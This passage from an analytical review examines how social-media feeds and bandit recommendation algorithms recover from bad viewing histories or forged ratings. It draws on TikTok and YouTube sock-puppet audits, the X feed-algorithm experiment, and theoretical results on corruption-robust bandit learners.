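The accounts described as showing "relapse" had started watching the topic again, so the old interest didn't come back by itself. The result shows that TikTok can relearn an interest within 200 videos. It doesn't show that the old history helped, since a recommender with no memory would also show more cooking to an account that starts watching cooking. To detect a trace of the old history, researchers would need to compare the account with one new to the topic that began watching it at the same moment. If the experienced account's feed filled with the topic faster, some of the history must have survived.

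A relapse can also be fairly mild. If one twin sees 4 topic videos in 200, the other needs to see only 15 to count as relapsed. However, Kaplan and colleagues report that the topic came to dominate many of the feeds again.

The difference between the two columns is better evidence of memory. The clones behaved alike in the third phase and differed only in how they had treated the topic before, yet 11 of 15 relapsed after skipping and only 5 of 15 after using the button. The numbers are small, but they suggest that TikTok keeps some record of a rejection. Alternatively, the button may have left so few topic videos in the feed that the account had little chance to revive the interest, much as a film with no viewers disappears from a simulated recommender.

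### One day of searches

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested a smaller disturbance on TikTok in January 2026. On the first day, 30 fresh accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" or "depression help" and watched 14 of the results. They then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day for a week. Ten accounts watched mental-health videos for an extra 25 seconds, ten skipped them and watched other videos for longer, and ten gave every video six to eight seconds.

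Mental-health videos fell sharply on the second day, then levelled off, for accounts that avoided the topic or watched everything equally. They made up 11 to 13 per cent of the feed for accounts that avoided them and 16 to 20 per cent for accounts that watched everything equally, compared with about 45 per cent for accounts that kept watching them. These figures seem to be averages that include the first day, so the later level was probably lower. Avoidance reduced the number of potentially harmful videos but not their share of the mental-health videos that remained.

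Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search leaves a lasting footprint. Most of the effect clearly disappeared within a day, but the footprint is less certain. Every account had searched for the topic, and an account that never had might also get some mental-health videos. The language model that identified these videos was only moderately accurate, so labelling errors could add to the apparent footprint. Even the avoiders watched each mental-health video for about seven seconds before skipping it, which TikTok may treat as mild interest.

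The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) carried a Washington Post analysis of the viewing histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users. It found that mental-health videos led to more of the same kind more easily than videos on many other subjects, including politics and cats, and were harder to get out of the feed afterwards. But viewing histories can't show how much of this is due to the recommender and how much to users, who may linger on such videos even while wishing for fewer of them.

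### Topics that fade while an account still watches them

Some topics disappear from a feed even when nobody tries to remove them. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) trained 32 accounts in September 2025, eight for each of four topics. Each account first watched 25 videos from one side of its topic. For the next 15 days, it browsed its feed for up to an hour a day, watching, liking and bookmarking every video from that side and every cooking video.

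The eight accounts trained on US politics encountered 5,117 political videos, and their share stayed high and steady. The flat-earth accounts encountered 735 videos on their topic, but cooking overtook it after five days. The vaccine accounts encountered 126, mostly near the start, and the climate accounts only 6. In a second group of accounts that had also watched cooking videos at the start, watching another 25 videos on the polarising topic after the third day made almost no difference.

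For three of the four topics, something in TikTok's system pulled the feed back towards popular and harmless material, even though the accounts kept watching. This restoring force could come from moderation rules or from what most users like. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity is the whole explanation, because the leading vaccine hashtags were about as widely used as the political ones. But the cooking videos probably helped by giving the recommender an easy alternative.

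A feed may therefore clear quickly after a burst of vaccine misinformation because of how TikTok treats vaccines, and a feed full of politics might take much longer. Special treatment could also explain why sports betting relapsed less often than cooking in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, since TikTok restricts gambling content. But TikTok also restricts some content about body image, and fitness still relapsed in four runs out of five after skipping.

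The same pull can limit counter-exposure. On TikTok, accounts trained on videos debunking the flat earth received an average of only eight videos about the subject in 15 days. A user who wanted to correct a flat-earth feed with debunking videos would probably have to search for them.

### Watching the opposite

In March 2021, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues had YouTube accounts watch 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking videos that the researchers supplied (*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, 2021). They did ten runs for each of five topics and labelled recommended videos by hand as promoting (+1), neutral (0) or debunking (−1). The table shows the average score of the top ten recommendations beside the video that was playing.

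| Topic | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

Only the 9/11 and vaccine recommendations became significantly worse in the promoting phase, so only they had clear damage to undo. The share of 9/11 recommendations that promoted the conspiracy theory rose from 14 to 43 per cent, then fell to 13. For vaccines, the share of promoting videos rose from 2 to 13 per cent, then fell to zero, while debunking videos ended at 37 per cent, three times their starting share. Search results never got worse overall.

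The apparent complete recovery within 40 videos may be partly due to where the recommendations were measured. Tomlein and colleagues took the first two measurements beside promoting videos and the last beside debunking videos. YouTube's sidebar shows videos related to whatever is playing, so a debunking video may have more debunking videos beside it regardless of what the account watched earlier.

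The same problem affects the best-known forgetting time for YouTube. In early 2023, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had accounts copy the viewing of 44 people who watched a lot of far-right videos, for either 30 or 120 videos. The accounts then switched to copying a randomly chosen centrist. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a centrist's, and it changed just as fast after the long history as after the short one. We would expect this if the sidebar depended mostly on the video playing, although it would have changed at once if it depended only on that video.

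The homepage is a cleaner test because no video is playing there. For the short-history accounts, its average political leaning also became neutral after about 30 videos, but it still showed some far-right videos when those accounts finished, 90 videos after the switch. After the longer history, the leaning declined more slowly. This fits the model of one reader and one feed, in which a longer record takes more counter-exposure to outweigh.

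*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete reversal of preferences rather than a switch to moderate material. It trained two software agents to imitate the viewing times of two real people and let them watch 400 videos on each of three Chinese platforms, Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. For the next 400 videos, each agent watched at length what its model would have skipped and skipped what it would have watched. On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5 to 6.25 per cent of one agent's feed and music took the top two places, but several of the old categories remained.

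On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), the mix of categories moved by 0.34 and 0.27 for the two agents on Bilibili, 0.27 and 0.24 on Kuaishou, and 0.29 and 0.11 on Douyin. The 0.11 may reflect hardly any response, because if a feed spread 400 videos evenly over a hundred categories, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.1 between two phases with no real change. With only two personas, the ranking of the platforms is also uncertain. The reversed agent has strong tastes of its own, so a high score shows that the feed follows new behaviour, not that it returns to where it began.

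### Buttons, deletions and resets

The most direct comparison of ways to clean up a feed comes from YouTube in August 2022. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had accounts watch 40 videos from alt-right, antitheist, left-wing or right-wing channels. Each account then repeated a single action 40 times. Before any of this, videos of the assigned kind made up 7 per cent of the homepage on average. Averaging their results over the four topics gives these shares:

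| Action | Before the clean-up | After the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Only refresh the homepage | 26% | 34% |
| Watch neutral news | 26% | 16% |
| Dislike the videos already watched | 26.5% | 14.5% |
| Delete them from the watch history | 26.5% | 7% |
| Dislike recommended videos | 30% | 20% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 34.5% | 18% |
| "Not interested" | 28.5% | 3.5% |

Accounts that only refreshed the page showed no sign of recovery; their share rose, but not significantly. YouTube apparently doesn't drop an interest just because an account ignores it for 40 page loads. Watching 40 neutral videos undid about half of the displacement, which fits the slow change Hosseinmardi and colleagues saw on the homepage.

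Deleting videos from the history brought the average back to where it had started, but the effect varied by topic. Alt-right and left-wing videos disappeared, whereas antitheist videos fell only from 32 to 24 per cent, even though 40 deletions should have removed them all from the history. The "Not interested" button left accounts with less of the topic, on average, than before they had watched any videos on it. That is ideal for someone who never wants to see the topic again, but less so for a user who liked a little political news before the attack.

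"Don't recommend channel" did what its name promises. The rejected channels almost vanished, but other channels on the same topic remained.

None of these actions had a significant effect on the sidebar. Liu and colleagues opened the same video at every measurement, which avoids the problem in Tomlein and colleagues' comparison. Their result supports the idea that the sidebar depends heavily on what is playing. But they had only five accounts for each action and topic, so they could have missed real effects. For example, the antitheist share of the sidebar fell from 28 to 6 per cent after neutral viewing, and even that drop was not significant.

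Many people can't benefit from these controls because they don't know about them. In Liu and colleagues' survey of American adults, about 44 per cent didn't know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button, and nearly two thirds didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". TikTok hides its "Not interested" option in the share menu or behind a long press. Survey respondents who had used YouTube's channel button to remove unwanted videos rated its effectiveness at 4.1 out of 5 on average, while those who had used "Not interested" rated that button 3.4. In the sock puppet tests, "Not interested" worked better. In an earlier field experiment by Ricks and McCrosky, which Liu and colleagues describe, the channel button did better, as it did in the survey. Volunteers in that experiment rejected whatever they disliked, on any topic, so many may have been trying to get rid of a particular channel.

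Clearing the whole history is the most drastic option. Tomlein and colleagues tested YouTube's reset by watching five videos on each of a few topics, clearing the history, then checking the homepage, recommendations and search results for traces of those topics. They found none. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also saw no trace of earlier topics after clearing their accounts. But five videos per topic is an easy test, and all three YouTube teams relied on the reset to reuse accounts, so any remaining traces would have affected their own starting points. A reset also deletes the good history. Someone with ten years of viewing history gets a newcomer's feed, which may be very different from the one they had before the attack.

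### Different yardsticks

The audits don't agree on what a recovered feed should be compared with.

| Audit | What the account did after the bad history | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Skipped or rejected the topic | Clones that kept watching, and fresh accounts |
| Jamie and colleagues | Avoided the topic or watched everything equally | Accounts that kept watching |
| Tomlein and colleagues | Watched the opposite | Its own recommendations at the start and after the promoting videos |
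| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Watched moderate videos | Accounts that kept watching, and a neutral average |
| *PersonaAct* | Reversed its preferences | Its own feed in the first phase |
| Liu and colleagues | Repeated one clean-up action | Its own homepage just before the clean-up |

Comparing an account that changed its behaviour with one that kept watching shows whether the change made a difference, but a feed can improve a great deal by that standard and still be far from normal. Comparing an account with its own past can show a return to the old level, but something else may have changed in the meantime. Fresh accounts come closest to a copy that never saw the bad material. Kaplan and colleagues included fresh accounts, along with a clone of an account that had skipped everything from the start.

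Measured recovery time also depends on the metric. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' study, the homepage's average political leaning recovered in about 30 videos, but some far-right videos still remained after 90.

All of these studies measure forgetting by the number of videos or clicks, and none left an account unused for weeks. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. If platforms give less weight to older records over time, a feed might recover while the user stays away, but these experiments did not test this.

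### How long the findings hold

A forgetting time measured on YouTube in 2023 may not apply to later versions of the platform. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments on what shapes a TikTok feed, more than three years after the first of them. The earlier studies had found that following a creator had the strongest influence, but in January and February 2025 watching a video had more influence than following. Two accounts that behaved identically now shared about 10 per cent of their hashtags, compared with 35 per cent in one of the original studies. Feeds have apparently become more varied, so researchers need more accounts to distinguish a small remaining effect of an old history from ordinary variation.

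TikTok's system may not have caused all of these differences. Mosnar and colleagues found that accounts in the earlier work had sometimes watched a smaller share of each video of interest than of other videos, which could have hidden the effect of watching. Their own results also depended on how they measured similarity. When they counted exact hashtag matches, feeds from different countries had almost nothing in common, but when they counted any partial match, about 65 per cent of video pairs were similar.

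They then discovered that some of their actions may never have reached the recommender. The records that TikTok released under European privacy law listed what the accounts had watched but left out most of their likes and follows. Records for ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap, whereas actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Pecher and colleagues used the website too, so their likes may have had little effect, though the recommender probably registered what they watched. Kaplan and colleagues used the app, and their "Not interested" clicks clearly had an effect.

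Platforms also look for bots. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during the study and fifteen more afterwards. If a platform limits what a suspected bot sees before banning it, researchers could mistake the restriction for forgetting.

New videos can change the results even if the algorithm stays the same. When Tomlein and colleagues repeated part of a 2019 audit of YouTube, recommendations about the moon landing had improved and those about vaccines had worsened, probably because of new content, including videos about Covid-19. A new song with "Chemtrails" in its title appeared in searches for the conspiracy theory.

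Mosnar and colleagues did not test recovery, so their results don't provide a new estimate of forgetting time. Repeating the recovery experiments regularly would show whether the old results still hold, but it would take a lot of work. Reproducing the TikTok studies took about nine person-months, partly because the original code was incomplete or unavailable and the website kept changing. The gap is larger for Instagram, which had not yet had any audits of this kind when Mosnar and colleagues reported in 2025.

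## Do people change back when the algorithm is switched off?

Sock-puppet audits can't show whether people keep the views they picked up from a bad feed after the feed recovers. The most direct evidence on people comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that switched the algorithm on for some users of X, formerly Twitter, and off for others. The experiment studied X's ordinary ranking, not an attack, but it raises the same question of whether people's views change back once the cause is gone.

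### On for some, off for others

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users, of whom 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

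This gave four groups. The last two columns cover only the 2,387 people who let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

| Feed before → during the experiment | People | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Following conservative accounts | Following political activists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 626 | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
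| Chronological → algorithmic | 580 | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 1,918 | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 1,841 | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% | 11.8% |

The effect of switching the algorithm on is the difference between the first two rows. An index of all the questions about policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions, which on a bell curve would take the median person to about the 55th percentile. Following of conservative accounts rose by 3.7 percentage points. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said the effects on opinion were small by the usual conventions but had emerged after just seven weeks (Dolan, 2026, *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*). The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly moved.

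Switching the algorithm off (the difference between the last two rows) had almost no effect. People whose algorithm was switched off scored 0.017 standard deviations higher on the index than people who kept it, which is slightly more conservative but well within chance. Their following of conservative accounts didn't change detectably either. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other.

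A clear effect in one group and none in another doesn't prove that the two effects differ. If switching off undid what switching on does, the two effects would add up to zero. Their sum is 0.141, with a standard error of about 0.05 implied by the published P-values, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The group that switched off was three times the size of the group that switched on, so it wasn't too small to show an effect.

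### Accounts that stay in the feed

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect on which accounts a person follows. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 2.9 percentage points more conservative posts, 5.9 points more posts from political activists and 15.5 points fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows whatever the followed accounts post. If they are right, resetting or replacing the ranking model wouldn't undo the damage, because the list of followed accounts is separate from the model.

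The extension recorded both feeds, including the one a person wasn't using, so the researchers could check what people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have seen if they had switched back to the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. There was no such gap before the experiment. If these figures are right, the newly followed accounts added more conservative material than the algorithm's own selection did, and switching the algorithm off would leave most of the increase in place.

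The estimate is rough, though, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they were typical of the whole sample, the comparison involved about 70 people in each group.

After people switched the algorithm off, their feeds showed more news from both liberal and conservative outlets, but the share of conservative posts did not change significantly. So the changes in their feeds would not be expected to move their opinions back.

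This mechanism works only if users choose to follow the accounts the algorithm promotes. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, said in an interview for T-invariant's *Social Networks* (2026) that the algorithm also promotes left-wing activists, but that people don't start following them as a result. By the same logic, a bot campaign that pushed clips into people's feeds would have this kind of lasting effect only where people liked the clips enough to follow whoever posted them.

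The last two columns of the table fit the explanation less well. If people keep the accounts that the algorithm introduces them to, long-term users of the algorithm should follow at least as many conservatives and activists as people who have had it for seven weeks. They follow somewhat fewer of both, and about as many activists as people who stayed on the chronological feed do. These differences are small and could be due to chance, and long-term users may differ from seven-week users in other ways. People may also drop many of these accounts later, which would act as a restoring force that a seven-week experiment is too short to detect.

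### Nobody went on and then off

The claim that the effects persist combines results from two different groups. Opinions changed among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and stayed the same among people who switched the other way. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. Inferring lock-in therefore requires assuming that the algorithm had once changed its long-term users' opinions too, although nobody measured those opinions before they began using it.

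That assumption could be wrong because people had chosen their own feeds. If the algorithm had never changed its long-term users' minds, switching it off would have had no effect to reverse. People on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out unmeasured traits. Someone who likes to be in control, for example, might both avoid the default feed and react differently to what it shows. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raised the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

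The table offers some evidence against this. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the newcomers' answers about Trump and Zelensky were close to those of long-term users, as they would be if the algorithm had moved both groups to the same views. But long-term users might have given those answers without the algorithm.

Users could also be recovering slowly. The published figures imply that the true effect of switching the algorithm off is between a shift of 0.03 standard deviations back toward liberal positions and a shift of 0.06 further toward conservative ones. Suppose long-term users had also been 0.12 standard deviations from where they would otherwise have stood. A return of nearly 0.03 in seven weeks would halve that displacement every four or five months. These users would recover almost completely within two years, but they would look locked in during this experiment.

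Opinions may also persist without reinforcement from followed accounts, if people keep a view until something gives them a reason to drop it, as agents do in averaging models with no anchor. An operator would need to know which explanation is right, because cleaning up follow lists helps only if those lists are maintaining the damage.

Reports about the experiment often treat these open questions as settled. A summary on Nature Asia says the effects endure after the algorithm is gone, and Timothy Graham of the Australian university QUT writes that the new following patterns lasted after people switched back. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that the followed accounts explain the asymmetry, whereas the paper claims only that they help explain it. T-invariant calls the shift irreversible, but when Zhuravskaya was asked in the interview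 whether the conservative tilt might weaken after several months or a year, she replied that the experiment was not designed to measure very long-term effects and that the team cannot say how long the effects last. She maintains, however, that they are more than a brief mechanical response.

Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the effect might intensify or fade with time. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, thinks the algorithm amplifies whatever attracts engagement and that users then adapt by following different accounts. He doubts that it persuades people directly. If he is right, removing those accounts should help reverse the effect.

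To find out, researchers could recruit only people who use the chronological feed and randomly divide them into three groups. One would stay on that feed, one would use the algorithm throughout, and one would use the algorithm for seven weeks and then return. Surveys on return and every few weeks afterwards would show whether the third group's opinions moved back toward the first group's. A fourth group could do the same as the third, but on returning unfollow every account it had added while using the algorithm. If only the fourth group recovered, the added accounts would explain why the third did not. If neither recovered, the change in opinion would have lasted even without those accounts.

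Such an experiment would need nearly 5,000 people across the first and third groups alone to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a remaining effect half the size of the original. That is about four times the number of chronological-feed users Gauthier and colleagues had.

### What Meta's experiment could and couldn't detect

Before the X experiment, the main evidence came from the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, a large study with Meta, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. Yet their political attitudes and polarization did not change detectably over a period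 of up to three months.

Meta's experiment may have produced a null result because the algorithm had little political influence to begin with. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, for instance, suggests that we may not be able to blame the algorithm for polarization. Gauthier and colleagues prefer the explanation that the algorithm had already changed whom people followed, and the chronological feed kept showing them those accounts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it only switched the algorithm off, and the result would be null whether the algorithm had no effect or had an earlier effect that persisted.

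Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their reading in experiments that took people off Facebook entirely. Quitting cuts off the followed accounts along with the algorithm. In 2018 it reduced political polarization, and in 2020 it reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the second result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But quitting also removes everything else on the platform, so it may have had more effect than switching off the algorithm because it is a much bigger change.

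All of these experiments treat individuals while everyone around them carries on as before. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking algorithm can also influence what people post, because some posts get more attention under it. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who were competing to rank well in the algorithmic one. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated that a chronological feed would consistently reduce the structural segregation of a debate as a whole, even though experiments on individuals had found no change in affective polarization. This estimate comes from a counterfactual analysis, not from switching a real platform over, but it raises the possibility that a population could recover when everyone's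 feed changes, even if users who switch alone do not.

### Removing posts instead of the algorithm

People who have long used an algorithmic feed can change quickly when someone alters the right part of it. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 American X users a browser extension that rearranged their algorithmic feed as it loaded (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility toward the other party or democratic norms, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days without intervention, the researchers ran two parallel experiments for a week, each with its own control group. The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment (727 people) and inserted extra ones in the other (529 people).

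Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 points warmer than their controls, and those who saw more ended 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization.

In the extension experiment, showing people fewer hostile posts had about as much effect as showing them more. This would make sense if followed accounts weaken the effect of switching off the algorithm, because the extension pushed down hostile posts whoever wrote them, while a chronological feed shows everything from followed accounts. The comparison is loose, however, because affective polarization didn't change in either direction in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

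Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended but not later, so nobody knows whether those who had seen extra hostile posts warmed up again. During the experiment, short surveys inside the feed showed anger rising or falling by about 5 points out of 100, and sadness by about 4. The final survey found no significant difference in either emotion, and the researchers concluded that these effects were probably short-lived. But that survey asked how often people had felt each emotion over the previous week, on a five-step scale, and could easily have missed a small change.

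A shorter exposure may have so little effect that there is hardly anything to recover from. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website resembling YouTube and ran four experiments on it with a total of 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some people were shown three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just seen, while others were shown a balanced set. The fourth experiment gave people fixed sequences of videos, some of which became steadily more extreme.

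The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced recommendations. Opinions barely changed. The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons showed no detectable shift. The exceptions included shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the third experiment.

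The average session lasted 23 minutes and the final survey came straight afterwards, so these experiments don't show whether the small shifts faded. They also provide little evidence about what months of exposure would do. Seven weeks of exposure on X also changed people's own accounts, whereas the site in these experiments was a temporary copy. Participants could like videos or save them for later, but nothing they did there altered their own feeds.

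If opinions persist after an attack, an obvious remedy is to show people opposing views, but this has had mixed results with real people. Liu, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Haroon and colleagues in which nudges led more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news, with no detectable effect on their attitudes. According to Piccardi and colleagues, showing people more content from the other party reduced polarization in one large field experiment and increased it in another.

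## How much false feedback can a learning algorithm absorb?

In the model of one reader and one feed, a bad feed could last because it changed what the reader clicked on. An algorithm can also lock into a worse option when its users' tastes never change, if false ratings make it stop trying the better one. The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, in which an algorithm, usually called the learner, repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees a reward for that option only. The learner doesn't know the options' average rewards, so it has to divide its choices between options that have done well and options it knows little about.

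Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best option. If option $i$ pays $\Delta_i$ less than the best one on average, and the learner chooses it $N_i$ times in $T$ rounds, then

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i \Delta_i\, N_i$$

With honest feedback, good learners keep this growing only as fast as the logarithm of $T$.

### Fifty forged dislikes

Suppose an app recommends one of two restaurants in each round. Users like the better one 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. A like counts as 1 and a dislike as 0. Before the app has any real ratings, bots submit 50 dislikes for the better restaurant and then stop.

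A greedy learner always chooses the option with the highest average rating so far. The better restaurant has an average of 0, which a single forged dislike would have been enough to cause. Once one user likes the other restaurant, its average is higher, and the learner never tries the better one again.

Bad luck can have the same effect without an attack. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews results showing that greedy learners get stuck on a worse option with substantial probability, even if they start with many honest samples. A greedy learner that is given a set of possible reward patterns, and acts on the one that best fits its data, can also get stuck. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows how misleading early data can lead it to a wrong pattern that still correctly predicts the reward of the option it recommends. The learner then keeps choosing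 that option and never gets evidence against the pattern.

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In round $t$, it chooses the option with the highest score

$$\text{average} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of ratings the option has. The bonus shrinks as ratings come in and grows slowly while the option waits. With $n$ forged dislikes and no real ratings, the better restaurant's score consists only of the bonus. If we treat the other restaurant's average as exactly 0.5 and ignore its own small bonus, the learner returns to the better one when

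$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}} > 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t > e^{n/8}$$

Every ten extra forgeries therefore make the wait about 3.5 times as long. When the other restaurant's bonus is included, the first return comes after about 3,300 rounds for 50 forgeries and about 400,000 for 100.

Once the learner returns, recovery feeds itself. After $k$ real ratings that average 0.6, the better restaurant's score is

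$$\frac{0.6\,k}{n+k} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n+k}}$$

The first real rating changes the better restaurant's score by about $\frac{1}{n}\left(0.6 - \tfrac12\sqrt{2\ln t/n}\right)$. With 50 forgeries, the bonus is 0.57 when the algorithm returns to the restaurant, so the average rises by more than the bonus falls and the score increases by about 0.006. The score climbs to about 0.73 over the next 170 ratings while the other restaurant's stays near 0.57, and after 250 real ratings the better restaurant is ahead on its average alone. These figures assume average luck. If the first real rating is a dislike, the algorithm doesn't choose the restaurant again for roughly another 300 rounds.

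Another common rule, called epsilon-greedy, chooses the option with the highest average rating except in a share $\varepsilon$ of rounds, when it picks at random. A few good ratings don't make it try the better restaurant more often, so its recovery doesn't speed up in this way. It has to collect all 250 real ratings through random picks. The table shows how long each learner takes until the better restaurant's average overtakes the other's.

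| Learner | After 50 forgeries | After 100 forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | never | never |
| UCB | 3,600 rounds | 400,000 rounds |
| Random choice in 10% of rounds | 5,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
| Random choice with probability $1/t$ | $e^{500}$ rounds | $e^{1000}$ rounds |

Choosing at random 10 per cent of the time makes recovery time proportional to the size of the attack, but it also sends 5 per cent of users to the worse restaurant forever. Reducing the rate of random choices as $1/t$ avoids most of these bad recommendations, but it makes the damage from an attack permanent in practice.

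Forged praise is much easier to correct than forged dislikes. If the bots had instead filed 50 likes for the worse restaurant, and the better one had an accurate record, even a greedy learner would recover in about 200 rounds. It would keep sending people to the worse restaurant, and their honest ratings would lower that restaurant's average.

### Cheap attacks on standard learners

An attacker who keeps interfering can control a standard learner while altering its rewards very little in total. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker picks a target option and lowers the reward whenever the learner chooses anything else. The paper proves that this makes UCB, and epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate that falls as $1/t$, choose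 the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Over $T$ rounds, the total alteration grows only as the logarithm of $T$, or slightly faster. The attacker doesn't need to know the options' true averages, but the theorem assumes the attacker can lower a single reward by any amount.

The attack requires little manipulation because, once the other options look bad, the learner tries them only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds, and the attacker has to act only then. Raising the target's rewards instead would require altering the feedback in nearly every round. In simulations with two options, epsilon-greedy chose the worse one 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack and 6 times without it. UCB chose the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 times without it.

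Bots on a real platform can add ratings but can't usually rewrite other people's. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, showed that this is enough. Their attacker waits until each competing option has a certain number of ratings, then adds a single batch of the lowest ratings the platform allows. If the batch pushes an option's average far enough below the target's, UCB will, with high probability, not try the option again before round

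$$e^{N\delta_0^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of ratings the option has and $\delta_0$ is a margin the attacker chooses. This is the same exponential law as in the restaurant example. The attacker can choose the moment so that this round lies beyond the end of the learner's run, and then leave. Since $N$ includes honest ratings, a popular option can stay suppressed for longer than an obscure one, although suppressing it takes more forgeries.

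### Learners built to withstand corruption

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) begins with a learner that permanently drops any option that looks clearly worse than another. An attacker can get the best option dropped by corrupting roughly the first $\log T$ rounds, and the learner can never recover.

Their remedy is to run several copies of this learner side by side, using each copy half as often as the one before. If the attacker makes 100 units of changes in total, a copy that runs in one round out of 128 receives less than one unit on average. This copy learns slowly but reliably, and when it drops an option, all the faster copies must drop it too. The attacker may mislead the faster copies at first, but the slow copy corrects them once it has enough data.

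To state what this achieves, let the corruption $C$ be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in that round. With $K$ options, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of this learner is at most about

$$K C \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i} + \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

where the sums run over the worse options. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the first term to $KC$. For the two restaurants, this lowers it from $20C$ to $2C$. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), adding the cost of corruption to ordinary regret in this way has become the standard benchmark. Neither learner needs to know $C$ in advance.

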